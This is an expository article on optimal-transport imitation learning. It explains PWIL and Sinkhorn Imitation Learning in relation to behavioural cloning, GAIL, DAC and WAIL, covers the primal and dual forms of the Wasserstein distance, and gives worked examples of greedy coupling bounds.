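# Optimal-transport imitation learning in primal form: PWIL and SIL

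## Imitation learning as matching distributions

Imitation learning trains an agent from recordings of an expert's behaviour, without access to the expert's reward. Many methods compare the distribution of situations and actions that the agent produces with the expert's distribution, and adjust the agent until the two match. One way to compare them is optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Two algorithms from 2020 compute a plan for this move and base the agent's reward on the plan's cost. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) introduced PWIL, and *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* (Papagiannis and Li, 2020) introduced Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL).

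### States, actions and rewards

Both algorithms use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the joint angles and speeds of a simulated robot. The agent picks an action, such as the torques at the joints, and the environment moves to a new state by a rule that may involve chance. One complete run is an episode. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the return is the sum of these numbers over an episode, often with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1. Because chance makes the return vary between episodes, reinforcement learning ordinarily maximises its mean, the expected return. Some papers instead minimise a cost, which is the negative of the reward.

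A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy assigns each action a probability that depends only on the current state. A history-dependent policy may also use what happened earlier in the episode. For example, a robot with such a policy could turn back the first time it enters a corridor and keep going the second time.

In imitation learning the agent sees no rewards. It has demonstrations, which are recorded state-action pairs from the expert's episodes.

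### Cloning the expert, or inferring the reward

The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the demonstrations, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The agent never has to act during training.

The training data come from states that the expert visited, but the running policy visits the states that its own actions lead to. After one wrong action, the agent may reach a state unlike any in the data, where its next choice is little better than a guess. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss. If the policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound is quadratic in T because the first error can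 happen at any of T steps and can affect up to T steps after it. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, a policy that stayed among the expert's states would make an average of 0.1 errors per episode, yet the bound permits an excess cost of 10. In some problems, the excess cost does grow quadratically.

DAgger, the remedy from Ross and colleagues, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in the states the learner reached, and retrains on all the data collected so far. The excess cost then grows as uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. However, DAgger needs an expert it can query during training, and u can be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query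 the expert.

Later theory is more favourable to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy by the negative log of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert and a policy that applies one rule at all time steps, the learner's shortfall in return relative to the expert grows only linearly with episode length. If the total reward of an episode stays within a fixed range, the shortfall does not depend on episode length, and the paper's tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game agreed with this. The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Quadratic growth remains for policies with a separate rule for each time step, and in general for stochastic experts.

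Inverse reinforcement learning takes a longer route. It looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then trains a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from a version written with a cost c:

$$\max_c \Big( \min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)] \Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)]$$

Here π is a candidate policy, π_E is the expert's policy, each expectation is the expected total cost of an episode, and H(π) measures how random the policy's choices are. The outer maximisation looks for a cost function that is low for the expert and high for other policies. The inner minimisation finds the best policy for the current cost function, which is a full reinforcement-learning problem. Classic algorithms are slow because they solve that problem again at every iteration of the outer loop. The solution is also not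 unique, because many cost functions can explain the same behaviour.

### The occupancy measure

Ho and Ermon found a shortcut by changing the object of study from the policy to the states and actions it visits. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of its state-action pairs, averaged over time steps and over episodes. For an endless run with discounting it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

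and for episodes of T steps without discounting it is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The factor (1−γ) makes the weights add up to 1; Ho and Ermon leave it out, so their measure is larger by a constant.

Expected return is an average of reward over this distribution. To see why, write the expected return as a sum over time steps, where each term is the reward of every pair times the chance of meeting that pair at that step. Adding up over time first, and over pairs second, gives

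$$J(\pi) = T \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

with 1/(1−γ) in place of T in the discounted case. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward that depends on the state and action, including one that nobody has written down.

A robot moves between three states: a depot, a corridor and a goal. Each episode lasts four steps and begins in the depot, where the only action is to move to the corridor. From the corridor, the robot can go forward to the goal or back to the depot. Once at the goal, it stays there until the episode ends. It receives a reward of 1 for each step at the goal and 0 everywhere else. In the corridor, the expert always goes forward, while the learner goes forward or back with equal probability.

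| State and action | Expert | Hesitant learner |
|---|---|---|
| depot, leave | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| corridor, forward | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| corridor, back | 0 | 3/16 |
| goal, wait | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The expert's return is 4 × 1/2 = 2, and the learner's expected return is 4 × 1/4 = 1. Counting rewards directly gives the same result for the learner, since half of its episodes reach the goal at the third step and collect 2, and the other half collect nothing. In the endless version with γ = 0.9, the goal has weight 0.81 for the expert and about 0.68 for the learner, and dividing by 1−γ gives expected returns of 8.1 and about 6.8.

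The learner's column in the table is its occupancy measure, which is an average over two kinds of episode. One kind has weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 on depot, corridor and goal, and the other has 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so no single episode matches the column. The episode distribution is the equally weighted collection of pairs from one episode. It records which pairs occurred but not their order. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, call the version with states alone a "bag of states". The expert's data are usually pooled demonstrations, with all recorded pairs combined into one distribution. PWIL compares one episode of the learner with that pool, whereas SIL compares single episodes of the learner with single episodes of the expert.

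The occupancy measure also determines the policy, within limits. In the table, dividing the learner's weight on going forward, 3/16, by the corridor's total weight, 3/8, recovers the probability of one half. Ho and Ermon rely on a theorem that, in the discounted setting, each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one Markov policy that uses the same rule at all times. The theorem does not cover history-dependent policies.

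Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to searching for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. If the choice of cost function is unrestricted, the match is exact. An exact match is useless in practice because a finite set of demonstrations misses most of the state-action pairs the expert might visit, and the learner would have to avoid every missing pair. A practical method needs a measure of closeness that tolerates gaps in the data and can be calculated with a reasonable amount of computation.

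### Adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's choice led to generative adversarial imitation learning, GAIL. It adds a second network, the discriminator, which takes a state-action pair and outputs a number D between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the pair came from the learner. Training looks for a balance point of

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) \;+\; \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\,\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big) \;-\; \lambda H(\pi),$$

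where the discriminator's updates raise the expression, the policy's updates lower it, and λ sets the weight on randomness. Each round runs the current policy to collect episodes, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and takes one reinforcement-learning step on the policy with log D as the cost. There is no inner problem to solve to the end.

For fixed policies, the best discriminator D is the learner's weight divided by the sum of the learner's and expert's weights. In the robot's world, D is 1 for going back in the corridor, 0.6 for leaving the depot, 0.43 for going forward and 0.33 for waiting at the goal. The penalty rises with D, so the learner should turn back less and spend more time at the goal. With this discriminator, the expression measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant and the entropy term. The divergence compares the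 two weights pair by pair, and *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still presents GAIL in these terms.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two older methods on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance with nearly every dataset size. On Humanoid, a walking figure, GAIL equalled the expert while cloning stayed below 60 per cent. But cloning needed less data on Reacher, an arm task. Researchers usually handicap cloning on purpose in such comparisons. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations, as Ho and Ermon had, and note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full recordings.

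Two methods derived from GAIL recur as baselines. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced the first, AIRL. When a learner matches the expert perfectly, GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, which leaves no reward to reuse in another environment. AIRL builds the discriminator from a reward term, which can depend on the state alone, and a separate term for the long-run value of states. It did about as well as GAIL at plain imitation and far better when the environment changed after training.

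The second is the discriminator-actor-critic, DAC. GAIL can need up to 25 million environment steps because each update uses fresh episodes. DAC trains the discriminator and the policy on stored past experience, which reduced the number of steps by a factor of 10 on average. The stored data come from a mixture of old policies, so the discriminator compares the expert with that mixture rather than with the current policy. A correction exists, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that DAC worked well without it.

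DAC also identified a bias in the rewards. One common way of converting the discriminator's output into a reward never produces a negative number, so it favours long episodes whatever the expert did. The paper's example resembles the robot's world, except that reaching the goal ends the episode. An agent that loops once through the starting state before finishing collects the first move's reward twice. With γ = 0.99, the loop increases the agent's return unless that reward is below about 2 per cent of the reward for finishing, and with a fully trained discriminator it is about 63 per cent. Using rewards that are never positive instead makes the agent end episodes early. DAC corrects these biases by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends.

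Other complaints concern training the two networks against each other. In their blog post on PWIL, *Imitation Learning in the Low-Data Regime*, Dadashi and Hussenot (2020) call adversarial methods "algorithmically unstable and difficult to deploy". Some of the evidence comes from researchers presenting a rival method, but it is concrete. Dadashi and colleagues could not get DAC to work on Humanoid even after an exhaustive search over its settings. When Papagiannis and Li ran GAIL on the same task, its score fell from 1,249 with 8 demonstrations to 496 with 16, though more data should not lower it. With 32 demonstrations it scored 6,253, against 6,303 for the expert. The complaint that adversarial methods learn slowly is weaker, since DAC needed fewer environment steps than PWIL on three of six tasks. Dadashi and colleagues reply that tuning a discriminator takes many runs, which also use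 environment steps.

The training signal can also be weak early on, when learner and expert may have no pairs in common. The best discriminator then outputs 1 on every learner pair, so the cost is the same however far that pair is from the expert's. Zhu and colleagues describe this discriminator as saturated, giving almost no gradient when the learner most needs guidance. The effect is milder with a real network, whose output changes gradually between data points, and DAC penalizes steep changes to stabilize training. Optimal transport addresses the problem more directly, because its value depends on how far apart the pairs are.

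### PWIL and SIL

Dadashi and Hussenot developed PWIL with Matthieu Geist and Olivier Pietquin at Google Research; the paper appeared in June 2020 and at ICLR in 2021. PWIL aims to minimize the Wasserstein distance between the agent's and the expert's state-action distributions, which is the lowest average distance that mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Computing an exact transport plan requires the whole episode, so PWIL uses a greedy plan that immediately assigns each new state-action pair to the nearest expert pairs with capacity left. The shorter the distance, the higher the agent's reward at that step. The demonstrations and a chosen distance fix the reward rule before training begins, so PWIL needs no discriminator or adversarial training. The reward for a given pair still depends on what the agent did earlier in the episode.

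Georgios Papagiannis and Yunpeng Li, of Imperial College London and the University of Surrey, followed in August 2020 with SIL. They objected that the error of PWIL's greedy plan is hard to quantify, and they compute a plan for the complete episode with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a fast iterative method. A network sets the cost of moving mass from one pair to another, and it is trained to increase the total transport cost while the policy is trained to reduce it. Papagiannis and Li point out that this network only sets the costs, whereas GAIL needs its discriminator to estimate the divergence itself. SIL's training still has the same min-max form as GAIL's, so only PWIL removes the adversarial part. When Papagiannis and Li replaced the network with a fixed cost function, training became steadier but the policies no longer imitated the expert well.

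## The Wasserstein distance and its two forms

PWIL aims to minimise the 1-Wasserstein distance, or W1. This distance has a primal form, which is a minimisation over transport plans, and a dual form, which is a maximisation over test functions. Both forms give the same number, but they lead to different ways of training an agent.

### Couplings

Suppose the learner has visited the points x₁ to x_T, with weights a₁ to a_T that add up to 1, and the expert's data are the points y₁ to y_D, with weights b₁ to b_D that also add up to 1. In imitation learning, each point is a state-action pair written as a list of numbers. The weights are usually equal, so each a is 1/T and each b is 1/D. Dadashi and colleagues picture the learner's points as piles of dirt and the expert's as holes. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table θ with a row for every pile and a column for every hole. The entry θ_ij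 is the amount of dirt that goes from pile i to hole j. No entry is negative, and

$$\sum_{j} \theta_{ij} = a_i \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad \sum_{i} \theta_{ij} = b_j \ \text{ for every column } j.$$

The row condition empties every pile, and the column condition fills every hole exactly.

The ground cost is the price of moving one unit of mass from one point to another. W1 requires a ground cost d that is a metric: it is the same in both directions, it is zero only between identical points, and a detour never costs less than the direct route. W1 is then the cost of the cheapest coupling:

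$$W_1 = \min_{\theta} \sum_{i,j} \theta_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j).$$

In the eighteenth century, Gaspard Monge posed an earlier version of the problem, in which each pile had to go to a single hole. This version sometimes has no solution. For example, with three piles of 1/3 and two holes of 1/2, at least one pile has to be split. Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in the 1940s. Moradi (2025) explains in *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications* that this also made the problem convex and therefore much easier to solve.

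A small case can be solved by hand. Suppose the learner's points are at 2 and 4 on a line and the expert's are at 0 and 3, each with weight 1/2. If p is the amount moved from 2 to 0, the row and column conditions fix the other three entries.

| | To 0 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2 | p, over distance 2 | 1/2 − p, over distance 1 |
| From 4 | 1/2 − p, over distance 4 | p, over distance 1 |

The total cost is 2p + (1/2 − p) + 4(1/2 − p) + p = 2.5 − 2p. This falls as p grows, and p can be at most 1/2, so W1 = 1.5. The best plan moves the mass at 2 to 0 and the mass at 4 to 3. The opposite matching, with p = 0, has a total cost of 2.5.

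The best plan here splits neither pile. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that whenever both sides have the same number of equally weighted points, some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. For other weights, some optimal plan has at most T + D − 1 entries above zero, so most entries in the table are zero.

### Distributions that do not overlap

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which GAIL minimises, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence are f-divergences, which compare two distributions by the ratio of their weights at each point and ignore the distance between points.

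In the simplest example, all of the learner's mass is at a point t and all of the expert's is at 0. The only coupling moves everything from t to 0, so W1 is |t|. The KL divergence of the learner from the expert is the average, over the learner's points, of the logarithm of the learner's weight divided by the expert's. The expert's weight at t is zero, so the divergence is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because it averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. Each distribution has weight 1 where the mixture has 1/2, so the result is log 2, or about 0.69, whether t is 0.01 or 100. This is why GAIL's training signal can be weak when the learner and expert have no pairs in common.

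In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) studied the same difficulty in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator network produces images and a second network judges them. They proved that W1 changes continuously with the generator's parameters if the generator's output does. Under a further regularity condition, W1 also has a gradient almost everywhere. Neither statement holds in general for the Jensen-Shannon or KL divergences.

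The benefit for imitation is less direct. It is usually impossible to differentiate through the agent's environment as one can through a generator's network, so the agent has to receive the distances as rewards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that W1 also neither makes GAN training convex nor rules out mode collapse, in which a generator produces only part of the variety in the data.

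### The dual form

The Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem gives W1 without any reference to a plan:

$$W_1 = \max_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \; \sum_{j} b_j f(y_j) - \sum_{i} a_i f(x_i).$$

The test function f assigns a number to every point. It is 1-Lipschitz if its values at any two points differ by no more than the distance between them, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y). On a line, the slope of f's graph therefore stays between −1 and 1. Without this limit, multiplying f by a large number could make the difference in averages arbitrarily large.

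One half of the theorem takes only a few steps. Take any coupling θ and any 1-Lipschitz f. Since the rows of θ add up to the learner's weights and the columns to the expert's,

$$\sum_j b_j f(y_j) - \sum_i a_i f(x_i) = \sum_{i,j} \theta_{ij}\big(f(y_j) - f(x_i)\big) \le \sum_{i,j} \theta_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j).$$

Every test function therefore gives a lower bound on W1, and every plan gives an upper bound. By the other half of the theorem, the best lower bound equals the best upper bound.

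In the example on the line, f(x) = −x has a slope of −1 everywhere. It averages −1.5 over the expert's points and −3 over the learner's, a difference of 1.5. The plan found earlier moves the learner's points an average distance of 1.5, so the function and the plan are both optimal. Along each move in that plan, f rises by the distance travelled, which is 2 from point 2 to point 0 and 1 from point 4 to point 3.

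This single-function dual requires the ground cost to be a metric. For a general ground cost c, the dual has two functions, u for the learner's points and v for the expert's, with u(x) + v(y) ≤ c(x, y) for every pair of points.

### A network as the test function

The dual suggests a way to train an agent: let a neural network play the part of f, and use its output as the reward. Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this in a method called WAIL. Its objective is

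$$\min_{\pi} \; \max_{r \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi),$$

where r is the reward network and H(π) again measures the randomness of the policy. Without the entropy term, the inner maximum is W1 between the two occupancy measures. It is also the largest amount by which the learner's average reward per step can fall short of the expert's under any 1-Lipschitz reward.

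The robot with the depot, corridor and goal illustrates this. Suppose any two different state-action pairs are at distance 1. A function that is 1 for going forward and for waiting at the goal, and 0 for the other two pairs, averages 3/4 for the expert and 7/16 for the hesitant learner. The difference, 5/16, is W1. The robot's real reward, which is 1 only at the goal, is also 1-Lipschitz under this metric, but on it the learner averages only 1/4 less than the expert per step.

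WAIL has to update its network r whenever the policy changes. In the example on the line, the best test function was −x, which rewards the learner for moving left. If that reward stayed fixed, the learner could keep moving left, past the expert's points, to −10 and −8. It would then collect far more reward than the expert, even though W1 would have grown from 1.5 to 10.5. The best test function for these new positions is x, which rewards moving right. The policy and network updates push the same expression in opposite directions. This is the min-max structure of GAIL, with W1 in place of the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

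WAIL alternates the two updates as GAIL does. Xiao and colleagues use a penalty to enforce the Lipschitz condition approximately. For each learner pair x and expert pair y, they subtract a term proportional to the square of any amount by which r(y) − r(x) exceeds d(x, y), where d is Euclidean distance. With a finite penalty, the result only approximates W1.

Other dual methods face the same difficulty. After every update, Arjovsky and colleagues forced each network weight into a narrow range such as −0.01 to 0.01, which they call "a clearly terrible way" to impose the condition. This limits the slope to some constant K rather than to 1, so even a perfectly trained network would give K times W1. A common alternative penalises steep gradients at sampled points, but *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this checks the slope only locally, while the theorem requires the limit everywhere.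 The 2021 paper *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* makes a stronger claim in its title, and it distinguishes the distance between two small samples from the distance between the distributions they were drawn from.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless report that, on nine control tasks, WAIL came close to the expert with a single demonstration of about 50 state-action pairs, and that it beat GAIL and behavioural cloning on almost all tasks and dataset sizes. On Humanoid, however, its performance dropped when they added demonstrations, which they suggest may be due to greater variance in the expert's behaviour. In their plots of the learned rewards for Humanoid, WAIL's reward varied smoothly, while GAIL's became nearly constant over most of the plotted area.

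### A minimisation inside a minimisation

A primal method puts the definition of W1 directly into the training objective:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \min_{\theta} \; \sum_{i,j} \theta_{ij}\, d(x_i^{\pi}, y_j),$$

where the superscript marks that the learner's points depend on its policy. Improving the plan and improving the policy both lower the same number, so no part of the training has to work against another.

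Errors also affect the two forms differently. In the primal form, any coupling, even a poor one, gives an upper bound on W1, so a policy that makes this bound small also makes W1 small. In the dual form, an imperfect test function gives only a lower bound, which a policy can reduce while W1 stays large. A network that breaks the Lipschitz condition may give no valid bound.

The primal form removes the adversary only if the ground cost is fixed, as in PWIL. SIL also computes its plan in primal form, but it learns the ground cost adversarially, which puts a maximisation between the two minimisations.

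| Method | Order of optimisation | What the network sets |
|---|---|---|
| WAIL | minimise over policies, maximise over test functions | the reward |
| PWIL | minimise over policies, approximately minimise over plans | no adversarial network |
| SIL | minimise over policies, maximise over ground costs, minimise over smoothed plans | the ground cost |

### What the primal form costs

W1 depends on the ground cost, which the user has to choose. If a joint angle is recorded in degrees instead of radians, differences in that angle count for about 57 times as much, and the best plan may change. The dual also needs a ground cost, since the Lipschitz condition is defined in terms of it. But Zhu and colleagues point out that the usual gradient penalties tie dual methods to Euclidean distance, whereas a primal method can use almost any cost.

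Finding the exact plan also takes time. The problem is a linear program, meaning that the cost and the conditions are linear in the entries of the table. With 1,000 points on each side, the table has a million entries. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) equates the problem with sending goods through a network at the lowest total cost, for which fast specialised algorithms exist. For one of them, the network simplex method, *Numerical Methods for Large-Scale Optimal Transport* (2022) gives a running time of about n³ for n points on each side, up to logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of points multiplies the work by about eight. The best theoretical bound the paper lists is about n to the power 2.5.

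These bounds describe the worst case for particular versions of the algorithms. Peyré warns that the network simplex method can need exponentially many steps on specially constructed problems, though it is one of the most effective exact solvers for problems of medium size. Faster methods don't guarantee an optimal plan. The Sinkhorn iterations in SIL each take time proportional to n² and find a smoothed plan. Zhu and colleagues also describe HiRef, a 2025 method for sets of equal size that reportedly runs in close to linear time. To run that fast, it needs a ground cost with a simple, low-rank structure. Its result is exact only if its subproblems are solved perfectly, which practical solvers may not do.

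Even a faster solver needs the complete episode, because the best match for one of the learner's points depends on the others. In the example on the line, the expert point nearest to 2 is 3, but the best plan moves 2 to 0 and 4 to 3. If the learner's other point had been −1 instead of 4, the best plan would have moved 2 to 3. The transport cost of each step, and any reward based on it, is therefore available only at the end of the episode. Dadashi and colleagues regard this delay as a problem for long tasks and for agents that learn while they act. They used an exact solver only to measure how close trained agents had come to the expert, not to compute PWIL's reward.

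## PWIL: a greedy plan turned into a reward

At each step, PWIL decides where that step's mass goes and never revises the decision, so it can give the agent a reward immediately instead of waiting for the end of the episode. The resulting greedy coupling often has a higher transport cost than the best plan.

### Filling the expert's capacity

PWIL uses pooled demonstrations. At the start of each episode, it gives each of the D expert pairs a capacity of 1/D. A full episode has T steps, and each of the learner's steps brings a mass of 1/T. After each action, the algorithm places this mass as follows:

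1. It finds the expert pair nearest to the learner's current state and action, among those with capacity left.
2. It moves as much of the step's mass there as fits, and adds the amount moved times the distance to the step's cost.
3. If the expert pair is now full, the algorithm removes it from the list until the next episode.
4. If some of the step's mass is left over, the algorithm returns to the first instruction. Otherwise it converts the cost into a reward and gives it to the agent.

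The cost of step i is therefore

$$c_i = \sum_{j} \theta^{g}_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j),$$

where x_i is the learner's state-action pair at that step, and row i of the greedy coupling θ^g records where its mass went.

When T equals D, each learner step fills exactly one expert pair, so the algorithm only has to look up the nearest pair and delete it. Otherwise it may have to split a step's mass. With three learner steps and two expert pairs, the first step puts 1/3 into a pair with capacity 1/2 and leaves room for 1/6. If the second step is nearest to the same pair, half of its mass goes there and half to the remaining pair. If researchers thin a 1,000-step demonstration to 50 pairs, each pair has room for the mass of 20 learner steps.

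The method takes little computation. Each search for a nearest pair either completes a learner step or removes an expert pair, so an episode needs at most T + D searches. Calculating the D distances at every step takes most of the computation. Dadashi and colleagues give a running time of order (|S| + |A|)D + D²/T per step, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of coordinates in the state and the action. For a whole episode, this is (|S| + |A|)DT + D². With n points on each side, the running time grows as n², compared with about n³ for the network simplex method.

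The example from the previous section, with learner points at 2 and 4 and expert points at 0 and 3, shows the drawback of the faster greedy plan when the learner visits 2 first.

| Learner's point | Expert points with capacity left | Destination | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The greedy cost is 2.5, while the best plan costs 1.5. The algorithm assigns the mass at 2 before the learner reaches 4, so it sends that mass to the nearer expert point, 3, and the mass at 4 must then go to 0. If the learner visits 4 first and 2 second, the greedy plan sends 4 to 3 and 2 to 0, which is the best plan. Unlike W1, the greedy cost therefore depends on the order in which the learner visits the points as well as on which points it visits.

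### From cost to reward

The distance d in the main experiments is a standardised Euclidean distance. Dadashi and colleagues join the state and the action into one list of numbers, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation in the demonstrations, and take the ordinary Euclidean distance. The reward is then

$$r_i = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\,\frac{\beta\, T}{\sqrt{|S|+|A|}}\; c_i\right), \qquad \alpha = \beta = 5.$$

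Because a step carries a mass of 1/T, multiplying its cost by T gives the average distance the mass travels. Distances also tend to grow with the number of coordinates, and dividing by the square root of that number corrects for this. If all the mass goes to one expert pair, the result is the typical difference per coordinate, measured in standard deviations. The reward has its maximum of 5 when this difference is zero, and falls to about 3.0 at a difference of 0.1, 0.41 at 0.5, and 0.03 at 1.

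Dadashi and colleagues tried the values 1, 5 and 10 for both α and β, and used 5 for all six tasks in their main comparison. Their derivation allows any function that falls as the cost rises, but the choice of function matters because the policy with the highest sum of exponentials need not have the lowest total cost.

The reward is also always positive, so an agent that falls over and ends its episode early loses the rewards of the remaining steps. This helps in tasks where the agent has to stay upright, but it is the same bias towards long episodes that Kostrikov and colleagues found in adversarial rewards.

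### An upper bound without a guaranteed gap

Over a full episode, the learner moves a total mass of 1 into expert pairs whose total capacity is 1. The algorithm never overfills a pair, so every pair is full by the end. The greedy plan is therefore a coupling, and its transport cost is at least W1. This argument applies only to episodes that run for all T steps, because an episode that ends early leaves some capacity unused.

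The two quantities are also zero in the same cases. If W1 is zero, the learner's points coincide with the expert's and have the same weights, so the greedy plan matches every step to an expert pair at distance zero with enough weight left. In practice, a learner that keeps moving cannot reach zero when the demonstrations contain only every twentieth step.

When W1 is not zero, the greedy cost can be many times larger. When T equals D, PWIL's rule is the greedy algorithm for a problem that computer scientists call online matching. In this problem, a set of servers, such as drivers waiting for passengers, is known in advance. Requests arrive one at a time, and each must go to a free server at once. In PWIL, the expert pairs are the servers and the learner steps are the requests.

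An example with four points on a line shows how badly the greedy rule can do. The expert's points are −1, 1, 3 and 7, and the learner visits 0, 1, 3 and 7 in that order. When two expert points are equally close, the rule picks the one on the right.

| Learner's point | Greedy destination | Distance | Best destination | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
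| 7 | −1 | 8 | 7 | 0 |

The learner visits three of the expert's four points exactly. But the greedy plan matches its first step to the expert point that should go to its second step, and each later match then covers twice the distance of the one before. The greedy distances add up to 15, while the smallest possible total is 1. With a mass of 1/4 on each point, the greedy cost is 3.75 and W1 is 0.25. Extending the chain to n points gives a ratio of 2ⁿ − 1, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 points. *The Power of Greedy for Online Minimum Cost Matching on the Line* (Balkanski, Faenza and Perivier, 2022) cites 2ⁿ − 1 as the greedy algorithm's worst-case ratio on a line.

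Itoh, Miyazaki and Satake (2020) prove in *Competitive Analysis for Two Variants of Online Metric Matching Problem* that the greedy algorithm's total distance is at most three times the optimum when the expert's data occupy only two positions, A and B. They first show that they need only consider n requests where the greedy algorithm sends the first half to A and the second half to B, while the best plan does the opposite. Let G be the total distance under the greedy algorithm, O the total distance under the best plan, and L the distance between A and B.

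Both positions are free during the first half, so each of those requests is at least as close to A as to B, and the greedy algorithm adds no more distance than the best plan does. For each request in the second half, the triangle inequality limits the extra distance to L. Together, these bounds give G ≤ O + nL/2. The distances from any request to A and to B add up to at least L, and summing over all requests gives nL ≤ G + O. Substituting this into the first inequality gives G ≤ O + (G + O)/2, so G ≤ 3O.

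In the example with expert points at 0 and 3, the ratio of the greedy cost to W1 was 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7. The ratio rises to 3 if the learner visits 1.5 and then 3, and the greedy plan matches 1.5, which is equally far from both expert points, to the one at 3. The greedy cost is then 2.25, and W1 is 0.75.

The worst cases need carefully placed points. Balkanski and colleagues proved that if both sides consist of independent, uniformly random points on a segment, the expected greedy cost is at most a constant times the expected optimum, however many points there are. Yang and Yu (2026), in *Optimal analysis of Greedy for stochastic online Euclidean matching*, extended this to cubes of three or more dimensions. In two dimensions, they found that the ratio grows as the square root of log n. Balkanski and colleagues also report that the ratio can grow as log n if an adversary places the servers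 on the segment and only the requests are random.

These theorems make a moderate gap plausible for PWIL, but they do not cover its setting. A robot's successive states lie close together and depend on its policy, so they are far from independent random points. The theorems also assume a fixed dimension, while the simulated humanoid has several hundred coordinates.

Papagiannis and Li argue that it is unclear how PWIL inherits the theoretical properties of optimal transport, because the greedy plan's error is hard to quantify. In the PWIL paper, Dadashi and colleagues defend the plan by comparing its cost with the exact distance, which they calculated with a transport solver at the end of evaluation episodes. They plotted both throughout training and describe the bound as "empirically tight".

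The objection is correct in theory, since a measurement on six tasks doesn't guarantee the same result on a seventh. How much it matters in practice depends on how training goes. Once the greedy cost is small, the gap must be small too. A loose bound does more harm earlier in training, when it can assign a high cost to good behaviour, as in the chain of four points.

### What "offline" means

Dadashi and colleagues say PWIL derives its reward offline, because the demonstrations and a few chosen settings fix the reward rule before training. In GAIL and DAC, the discriminator keeps learning, so the same episode can earn different rewards early and late in training. SIL's cost network also changes during training, with the same effect.

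PWIL's agent collects its own experience over a million or more steps. "Offline" therefore has a different meaning here than in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains only on stored data.

The same state-action pair can earn different rewards at different points in an episode. In their blog post, Dadashi and Hussenot write that PWIL's reward function "does not change", which is true only if the function takes the whole episode so far as its input. In the robot example, the expert's four pairs are leaving the depot, going forward in the corridor, and waiting twice at the goal. Suppose that any two different pairs are at distance 1, and that the learner leaves the depot, turns back in the corridor and leaves the depot again. The first departure matches the expert's, so its transport cost is 0. The second departure is the same action in the same state, but its transport cost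 is 1/4 because the expert's only matching pair is already full.

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward depends on the current state and action. In PWIL, it also depends on which expert pairs have capacity left, which the agent does not observe. The best action can therefore differ between two visits to the same state, but a Markov policy has to treat both visits the same way. Zhu and colleagues describe this dependence on history as the tradeoff PWIL makes to avoid adversarial training.

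PWIL's reward does not depend on the order of the expert's steps, so the agent can match an expert step at any point in the episode. Dadashi and colleagues contrast this with methods that compare the agent at time t with the expert at the same time t. Those methods generalise poorly when episodes begin in random states, because the agent may need to make the same movements at different times.

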